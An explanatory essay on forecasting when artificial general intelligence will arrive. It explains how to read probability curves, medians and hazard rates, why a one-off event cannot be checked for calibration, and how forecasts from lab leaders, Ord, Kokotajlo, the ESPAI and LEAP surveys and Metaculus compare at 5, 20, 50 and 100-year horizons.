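# AGI timelines: expert disagreement and how to state and calibrate forecasts over 5, 20, 50 and 100 years

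## What a timeline forecast says and how to read one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that can do almost any mental task a person can. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will first exist. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers, economists and professional forecasters publish these forecasts, and others rely on them to decide how urgently to regulate AI, what research to fund or whether to begin a ten-year project. The forecasts differ by decades, and many forecasters are also that uncertain about their own estimates. The same person may consider both 2028 and 2055 plausible.

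A timeline forecast is better written as a timeline distribution, which gives the forecaster's probabilities for every possible arrival date of a defined milestone, including "never". The public often hears only a single year, but two people can name the same year and still believe quite different things. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, weighed his own judgement against the output of his group's computer model. He kept the model's median date but widened the forecast on both sides, to 9% for AGI by the end of 2026 and 6% for no AGI even in 2050 (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

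### One curve, several dates

Kokotajlo's forecast is a good example to learn from because he publishes the whole curve and has a reputation for expecting AGI soon. His milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which his group calls TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI). The philosopher Toby Ord reproduced the curve in his March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* and read off its main numbers.

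The curve is a probability density. Its height above a given year shows how much probability Kokotajlo puts on the milestone arriving in that year. The area under the curve from today to a given date is the cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. The chance of arrival in 2028 can be much lower than the chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

The mode is the date at which the density is highest. Here it is 2028, the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that TED-AI will have arrived by then. The curve rises steeply to its peak and falls slowly afterward, so almost three-quarters of the probability lies later. The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. When Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential terms, the next term is the most likely at 35%, even though 2028 falls in the current term, which gets 28%.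 The term after next gets 13%, and everything beyond it gets 24%.

The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as December 2030. The curve has no distinctive feature at that point. Forecasters use the median more than the mean partly because the mean has no finite value if there is any probability that AGI never arrives.

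A forecaster's 80% band runs from the date by which they give AGI a 10% chance of having arrived to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. Kokotajlo's band starts in 2027 and ends some time after 2050. He still gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive outside this wide range, 10% before it and 10% after.

Ord could therefore fairly report the same belief as "2028", "2030" or "some time in the next 25 years". The first is the year he thinks most likely, the second is the point by which he puts the odds at even, and the third is the range he finds credible. He warns, though, that most listeners would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five.

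The same numbers also give a hazard rate, which is the probability per year that the milestone arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose TED-AI has not arrived by January 2029. The 28% for the current term is then ruled out, and the probability of arrival in the next term rises from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%. If the yearly rate *h* is constant over that four-year term, then (1 − *h*)⁴ = 37/72, and *h* is about 15%. In the table below, the shares for the three terms come from Ord, and the other figures are calculated from them.

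| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | about 10% |
| January 2037 to end of 2050 | under 14% | under 90% | at most about 6% |

The hazard rate peaks later than the density and then drops, which produces the long right-hand tail. The drop is reasonable because, if AGI looked close in 2026 and still has not come by 2037, the problem was probably harder than it looked, and each further year should get a smaller chance.

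The never share is the probability that the milestone does not arrive at all, or not before a stated last date. Kokotajlo's curve limits this share but does not determine it, because the more than 10% of his probability that lies beyond 2050 covers both a later arrival, such as 2060, and no arrival at all. In December he wrote down 6% for no AGI even in 2050. That figure evidently comes from a different curve, since a curve with only 6% left in 2050 would have passed 90% earlier. In the tail, the cumulative probability hardly rises from one year to the next, so a few percentage points can move the end of the band by a decade or more. The far end is therefore usually the least stable number in a forecast of this kind.

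Some forecasters instead report a conditional median, which is the median date assuming the milestone is reached at all, or is reached before a stated date. The choice hardly matters for Kokotajlo. If he meant a full 10% as "never", his conditional median would fall where the curve reaches 45%, around the middle of 2030. The choice matters a great deal for a forecaster who gives 40% to "never". Only 60% is then left for arrival at any date, so the conditional median falls where the curve reaches 30%, while the ordinary median still falls at 50%. Those two dates could easily be decades apart.

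Newspapers have compared different statistics when reporting changes in a forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, depicted AI systems taking over AI research in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, although his median had moved to 2028. When his group published new numbers the following winter, the Washington Post compared the old mode with his new median. It and several other papers also compared the old mode with a run of the model in which every parameter was set to its median value, a result that the AI Futures Project notes can differ significantly from the median of the model's simulations. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and his mode by roughly one (the milestones behind the two modes are close but not identical), whereas comparing the old mode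 with the new median gives an apparent shift of three and a half years.

A forecast is also made on a particular date, and sometimes under a stated assumption. A few weeks after Ord's essay, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and specified that they now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast on that assumption leaves out any deliberate slowdown by governments, so it should be earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen. The curve in Ord's essay is a worked example from March 2026 and no longer represents Kokotajlo's view.

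### Calibration and sharpness

A reader can understand a forecast correctly and still not know whether to believe it. Statisticians judge probability forecasts on two properties, and weather forecasting is the standard example of both.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. The statistician A. P. Dawid illustrates it with rain forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds at other percentages. The same test applies to ranges. If a forecaster gives a 75% range for each day's maximum temperature, the temperature should fall inside it on three days out of four.

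Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 5% on two-thirds of days and 80% on the rest, and it rains on 5% and 80% of those days respectively, which averages to 30% overall. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster has more sharpness, meaning more concentrated forecasts. Sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, whereas measuring calibration also requires the outcomes.

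Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made the same point with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round the computer drew a random "state of the atmosphere", then drew the weather from a normal distribution centred on that state, with variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw the state and issued exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and always issued the long-run distribution, with variance 2. The calibration test used the cumulative probability that each forecaster had given to the value that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes fall below the forecaster's 10% point, another tenth between the 10% and 20% points, and so on. Both forecasters passed, but the climatological forecaster's 80% bands are about 41% wider (3.62 units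 against 2.56). Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A useful timeline forecast has to be both reliable and narrow enough to plan around. Someone who answers "between 1 and 500 years" about every new technology will seldom be wrong, but that answer is almost no use to a planner. A forecast of "2029, give or take a year" is more specific, but it is useful only if such claims from that forecaster tend to come true.

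### An event that happens once

AGI arrives at most once, so a forecast of its date can't be tested for calibration the way daily weather forecasts can. Suppose TED-AI appears in January 2033. Kokotajlo's cumulative probability for that date was 63%, so his record on AGI dates would be a single number, 0.63, which can't show whether his results are evenly spread. If TED-AI instead appears in early 2027, before his 80% band begins, that wouldn't show that he was poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees one outcome in five fall outside such a band.

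Revising a timeline forecast does not give us more outcomes to check it against. The AI Futures Project has compiled Kokotajlo's medians since 2018. They started at about 2070, reached 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November, stayed at 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, and then moved back to December 2030. All of them will be checked against a single arrival date, just as a meteorologist who revises tomorrow's forecast a dozen times has still forecast only one day. Adding more forecasters does not help either, since they are all forecasting the same event.

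So a person can be calibrated on a class of forecasts similar to AGI dates, but not on AGI dates themselves. The class might be the dates on which AI systems will reach particular test scores, or the arrival of other technologies that people predicted decades ahead. Forecasters have to judge which class is similar enough, and even for rain, Dawid doubted that they would agree on which days are alike in all relevant respects. Calibration can also worsen as forecasts look further ahead. Bickel and Kim (2008), whose findings *NWS Calibration* summarises, analysed about 169,000 rain forecasts from The Weather Channel and found them relatively well calibrated less than three days ahead and less reliable beyond that. A good record on questions about next year is likewise weak evidence about the reliability of a 20-year forecast.

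A forecaster's assurance that their forecasts are well calibrated is not evidence that they are. Dawid proved that anyone whose successive forecasts obey the laws of probability must expect them to turn out well calibrated, whatever their past record, so only outcomes can reveal poor calibration.

A probability for AGI is still meaningful. On the view Dawid works with, a probability is a degree of belief, and there need not be a "true" probability for it to match. In betting terms, if Kokotajlo gives 28% to TED-AI by January 2029, he should regard $28 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if TED-AI arrives by then. But because its arrival is a single event, we can't directly check whether his probabilities are good.

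### Why 5, 20, 50 and 100 years

Forecasts are easier to compare as cumulative probabilities at a few fixed horizons than as full curves, and those probabilities keep most of the curve's information. Horizons of 5, 20, 50 and 100 years from October 2026 end in 2031, 2046, 2076 and 2126.

Events will provide evidence about a five-year forecast while the forecaster and his critics are still around to discuss it. Kokotajlo's March curve, for example, implies a little over 50% by October 2031. Near-term forecasts also have implications that can be checked sooner, such as benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The link is loose, because people can expect rapid benchmark gains and still hold long timelines if they think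 benchmarks are a poor proxy for general ability.

People plan careers and pay off power stations over about twenty years. Ord lists projects that take years to yield much, such as doing a PhD, starting a research field or rising through a large organisation, and estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact. Whether such a project makes sense depends on the probability that AGI arrives before it yields results, which a median does not show. On Kokotajlo's curve, the probability of arrival by 2046 is somewhere between 76% and 90%.

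The 50- and 100-year probabilities show how likely a forecaster thinks it is that the milestone will come very late or never, which a single headline year hides. An 80% band that ends "after 2050" cannot be turned into a 50-year probability, and Ord's own band, for a somewhat different milestone, ends about 100 years out. Asking for both probabilities also helps distinguish a late arrival from none. A forecaster who gives 90% by 2076 and 91% by 2126 thinks that if the milestone has not come within 50 years, it probably never will, or not for centuries, whereas one who gives 90% and 98% thinks it will probably come in the 50 years after that.

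## How far apart the forecasters are

Few forecasters publish a probability for each of the 5, 20, 50 and 100-year horizons. Most publish a single date, and as of late 2026 those dates range from 2028 to the end of the century. They differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently, so each number below comes with its milestone and the date of the forecast.

### Company leaders, independent forecasters and sceptics

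The people who run the leading AI laboratories give some of the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in an August 2026 interview that he expects AGI within two to three years, or in 2028 or 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Around the end of November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, amid a run of AI-assisted scientific results that other researchers had only partly checked.

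Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said it would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ord quotes both remarks in his Forethought essay.

The heads of AI laboratories see unreleased systems before outsiders do, which is a good reason to take their dates seriously. But they also raise money based on what they expect to build. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis has acknowledged he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. A date given partly as a warning may not be the speaker's median forecast.

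Independent forecasters are more spread out. In April 2026 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, put his median for the automated coder at mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's. (An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.) In the same update the project moved its medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's at roughly mid-2029. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% band from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar role, and the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2045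 for the full automation of remote work.

The best-known sceptics mostly argue about how AGI will be reached. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun holds that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made similar criticisms for years. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy" (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026 AI had apparently solved hundreds of open problems, although mathematicians had yet to validate the most famous result. Neither man's position can be converted into a probability of AGI by 2031 or 2046. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, did give a date. He told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, which is ten years sooner than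 Erdil's median for remote work. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that people with "long" timelines used to see no sign of AGI within 30 years, and many now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20.

### What the surveys find

The large surveys give later dates than the laboratories. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers answers from 2,778 researchers in the October 2023 round, all of whom had published in one of six leading venues the year before. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two of those venues. Each person gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's points and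 averaged the curves.

Their main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which also gave a 10% chance by 2027. The newest round puts the 50% date at 2042. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so this figure is nearly two years old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

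The same surveys give a far later date for the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Its 50% date was 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round, 56 years after the HLMI date. The two milestones sound nearly identical, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, though the wording and order of the questions may contribute. They also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved toward human level since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years from 2023, close to the HLMI date and far from the FAOL date. This makes it somewhat less likely that the HLMI date is an accident of wording, but the projection covers single areas of AI and ignores any acceleration. Anyone who quotes 2042 as "what AI researchers think" should also quote 2098 for FAOL.

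The direction of any bias in the ESPAI sample is unclear. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, which would make the forecast dates too early. AI Impacts suspects that its latest sample has too few researchers from the frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from, and that would make the dates too late. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of invited researchers replied at similar rates in 2023, but comparing response rates can't detect bias from leaving people off the invitation list.

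The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is smaller, and its organisers chose its members. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters, selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and members of the public answer the same monthly questions. In the first three waves, the median expert expected much slower progress than the laboratory heads did. Differences between the four expert groups were small and rarely statistically significant, so the disagreement is not mainly between professions.

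In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 80%. Assuming the panel does come to agree, the experts gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

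Two other groups expect AGI sooner. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely. They took AGI to mean AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The median answer was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who think AGI is near are more likely to make AI safety their career, so this group probably leans early. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the community forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 in late July 2026, based on about 1,900 forecasters. For a weaker milestone, "weakly general AI", it was August 2028.

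### The forecasts on one scale

Two of these forecasts need some arithmetic before they can go in a common table. LEAP's 2050 is a conditional median, so it leaves out the 20% chance that panellists give to no agreed AGI before 2100. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional median falls where the conditional curve reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points, at about 2057. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore puts the panel's median about seven years too early.

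The multiplication is only approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the median of a product is not usually the product of the medians. Suppose three experts put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 20%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 40% and 18%, with a median of 20%. An exact figure would require multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

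Ord gives a 10% chance by 3 years, 50% by about 12 years (2038) and 90% by 100 years, so his probabilities at 5, 20 and 50 years have to be interpolated. Because timeline distributions have long right-hand tails, we use the logarithm of time and convert the probabilities to normal *z*-scores, which are −1.28, 0 and +1.28 for his three points. We then assume that *z* is linear in log time on each side of the median. Five years lies 63% of the way back from 12 years to 3 on the log scale, so *z* is −0.81 and the probability is about 21%. The same method gives 62% at 20 years and 81% at 50.

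Ord separately puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The calculation did not use that statement, so its match with the calculated figure is a small check on the method. The 20- and 50-year figures depend more on the assumed shape of the distribution. Interpolating the probabilities themselves against log time would give 60% and 77%. The horizons are counted from his March 2026 essay, and moving the first to October 2031 would add about three percentage points.

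In the table, an asterisk marks a number calculated from stated figures. Where a forecaster gave only a median, the cells on either side of it show "under 50%" and "over 50%". Other cells stay blank. Kokotajlo's row uses the March 2026 curve, from before he moved his median to an earlier date.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Date given | By 2031 | By 2046 | By 2076 | By 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
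| Amodei, February 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | possibly 2026 or 2027 | "almost certainly" | | | |
| Hassabis, August 2026 | Full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028–2029 | | | | |
| Legg, about November 2026 | AGI | 2028 | at least 65%* | | | |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 (median) | just over 50%* | 76–90%* | | |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 | under 50%* | over 50%* | | |
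| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Over 90% of 2025 jobs automatable | 2033 (median) | 25–50%* | over 50%* | | |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 (median) | 21%* | 62%* | 81%* | 90% |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 (50% date) | under 50%* | over 50%* | | |
| Erdil, quoted March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 (median) | | about 50%* | | |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of panel agrees AGI exists | 2047 (conditional median) | | just under 40%* | 40–80%* | at least 80%* |
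| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of panel agrees AGI exists | 2050 (conditional median) | under 20%* | 20–40%* | 60–80%* | at least 80%* |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 (50% date) | | | under 50%* | over 50%* |

For 2031, the figures run from under 20% for LEAP's experts to at least 65% for Legg. Some of that gap comes from different definitions of AGI, since LEAP's standard is demanding and most of a panel has to agree that a system meets it. Only Ord's and LEAP's forecasts are detailed enough to give a usable figure for both 50 and 100 years, and those figures do not differ by much.

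### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

Forecasts can be widely spread because people are each confident about different dates, or because they share much the same broad uncertainty. The variance of the forecasters' pooled distribution equals the average variance of their individual distributions, which measures uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which measures disagreement. For example, if two forecasters have mean dates of 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, the average individual variance is 100. Their means each lie 10 years from 2045, so the variance between them is also 100. If they agreed on a mean but kept their standard deviations, half the total variance would remain.

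Murphy and colleagues analysed the questions in LEAP's first three waves on which panellists could express uncertainty. They attribute 49% of the variation in answers to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. Those questions covered topics such as benchmark scores and AI use at work by 2030 or 2040, so the split for AGI dates could be different.

For AGI itself, individual curves suggest that each forecaster is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's March median and Ord's are eight years apart, but Kokotajlo's 80% band is more than 23 years wide and Ord's is 97 years wide. Ord makes a similar point about 2023 forecasts for the automation of remote jobs. Those forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, overlapped heavily despite very different medians.

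Some published ranges show only one of the two kinds of spread. The 2031–2036 range from the AI safety summit is a range of medians, so it shows that the attendees agreed with one another but not how unsure each of them was. The shaded band around ESPAI's averaged curve measures how precisely the survey estimates the average respondent's view, which is neither kind of spread. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, and Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

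In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In total, 66% of respondents said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. This doesn't mean AGI has a 66% probability of arriving by 2031, because the respondents didn't say how sure they were.

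### What they disagree about

**Forecasters disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research.** If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation could help build the next one faster. Suppose AGI is 15 years away at today's pace. If progress ran three times as fast from now on, it would be 5 years away. Two forecasters who agree on everything about current systems can therefore name dates a decade apart if only one of them expects that speed-up.

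The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) broadly agreed that AI would first help with programming, then handle parts of research projects under human direction, and eventually run whole research cycles. They differed widely on when this would happen and how fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked for the probability of progress speeding up threefold, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so forecasters disagree partly about whether AI will get that good and partly about what would follow if it did.

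The argument for a slower effect is that research has bottlenecks. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model, a wait that faster coding does little to shorten. People also disagree about what AI can already do. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of respondents thought AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, while 35% thought this was still 3 to 25 years off.

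A single judgement can shift the AI Futures Project's forecasts by months. The project's model extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In April, Kokotajlo cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. He estimated that the length AI can handle doubles every four months. On a steady trend, the cut alone removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the automated coder forward by about six months.

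In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods suffice and 26.2% said they might. Believing a breakthrough is needed doesn't imply a long timeline, because one can come soon, especially in a field with this much money and talent. Since 66% also said AGI already exists or will come within five years, at least 18% must have given both that answer and the breakthrough answer.

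Similarly, Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems in April 2026, and in August he still expected AGI in two to three years. LeCun thinks the whole approach has to change, and a new approach has no track record for estimating how long it will take. Those who think current methods suffice can point to years of steady gains from scaling and refining them. Skeptics reply that a trend in measured skills is weak evidence about abilities the tests leave out, such as learning from months of experience in one job.

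**How fast benchmark gains carry over to real work.** In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on tasks closer to ordinary jobs than most benchmarks. They collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Progress was gradual across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect 88–97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030.

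That supports fairly short timelines for text-based office tasks, but success at those tasks would fall well short of AGI. The projection covers only tasks that language models could plausibly attempt, and it is for output of minimally sufficient quality. Jobs also involve series of tasks. If a project needs ten such tasks to go right and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole project succeeds only about 60% of the time, unless someone catches the errors. Physical work adds a further delay, and some of the summit's attendees said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

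The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, found that by October 2026 AI had beaten most forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue, but that large effects on GDP and employment, which most forecasters did not expect, had not appeared. Slow adoption also delays some milestones more than others. ESPAI respondents are told to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption, so years of delay in offices and factories would not change the correct HLMI date. Ord's milestone requires that AI is actually doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, so the same delays could push it back by years.

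## Defining the event and its resolution

A forecaster first needs to choose a milestone, such as HLMI or Ord's, and write down what would count as reaching it, who will decide that it has happened, and what the forecast assumes about the rest of the world. Otherwise, as Murphy and colleagues point out, people with opposite views can each claim to have been more accurate. The researchers who told Cybernews that AGI already existed may not disagree with LEAP's experts, who mostly put it decades away, if the two groups define AGI differently.

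### What would count

These are the definitions behind most of the forecasts in the previous section.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work | Limit on cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than the workers | Not stated |
| FAOL | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than the workers | Not stated |
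| LEAP's AGI | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times the cost of human labour | Majority of the panel |
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Excluded | None stated | Not stated |
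| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes a Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns, a school mathematics exam and a hard video game | Excluded | None | Metaculus staff |
| Metaculus, "first general" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, broad exam questions and coding problems, and assembles a model car | One task | None | Metaculus staff |
| Ord's transformative AI | AI could take over the world if it were misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Not stated | None | Not stated |

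Several of these milestones have more than one condition. The last condition to be met sets the date, so adding a condition can never make that date earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four tests an 80% chance of being passed by 2035. The chance that AI has passed all four by then is 80% if it would pass either all of the tests or none, and 41% (0.8⁴) if the results are independent. The true figure probably lies between the two. The same applies to Ord's milestone, since AI might double the pace of science years before it could take over the world, or the other way round.

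LEAP compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025. Without that date the standard would keep rising, because accountants in 2035 will have better tools than accountants today. However, a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own article states the definition loosely. It describes the milestone as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile.

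HLMI and FAOL depend on what is feasible, so "feasible" needs a definition too. For its narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. This definition is reasonable, but if no laboratory tries a task, nobody can check whether it was feasible.

The automated coder milestone also depends on a hypothetical choice between losing the human engineers and losing the AI, and it can be reached while the engineers are still very useful. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with both engineers and AI, 35 with AI alone and 30 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers, so it has an automated coder, even though the engineers still nearly triple its output.

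### Two similar definitions, 69 years apart

The 50% dates in ESPAI's 2023 round were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. But an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. Taken literally, the definitions therefore imply that a person's probability of FAOL by any date should be at least as high as their probability of HLMI by that date.

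Individual respondents may not have broken this rule, because different participants answered the two questions. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the HLMI question received 1,714 responses and the FAOL question 774. The survey assigned questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views, and most of the gap must come from the questions. The gap also appeared in earlier rounds. It was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, calculated from the dates that Grace and colleagues report.

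A difference in the questions' assumptions could explain part of the gap, but not much of it. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL answers may allow for wars and collapses that the HLMI answers leave out. But the HLMI forecast passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, which puts it at roughly 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast has only just reached 10%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to expect it to prevent the milestone in two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise arrive by 2037.

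The order of the questions is a more likely cause, though this is conjecture. Before they reached the FAOL question, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just given a late date for that occupation is unlikely to give an early date for all occupations. People answering the HLMI question did no such exercise, and many may have pictured typical tasks when they read "every task".

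If this explanation is right, the researchers had no settled belief about the event that better wording could have revealed, and they built their answers from whatever the question brought to mind. The group's forecast is incoherent, even if no individual was inconsistent. The FAOL answers may be closer to what both definitions literally require, because those respondents had thought about the hardest cases. Changes in the forecasts over time are not fully reliable either. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

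Forecasters can run the same check on themselves by writing down a median date for HLMI, then a median date for machines mastering the occupation they expect to be last. If the occupation's date is later, at least one of the two dates has to change.

### Measurement, judges and votes

Measurement can settle some questions. METR, a research organisation, produces the measure of task length that the AI Futures Project extrapolates. In spring 2026 LEAP asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so anyone could immediately check how the forecast was doing.

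The drawback is that a measurement covers only what the instrument tests, in this case software tasks. The instrument can also change. METR replaced version 1.0 of its measure with version 1.1 early in 2026, and the AI Futures Project cited the faster trend in the new version as one reason for moving its forecasts earlier. A question that relies on such a measurement should specify the version and how the question will be resolved if the organisation stops publishing.

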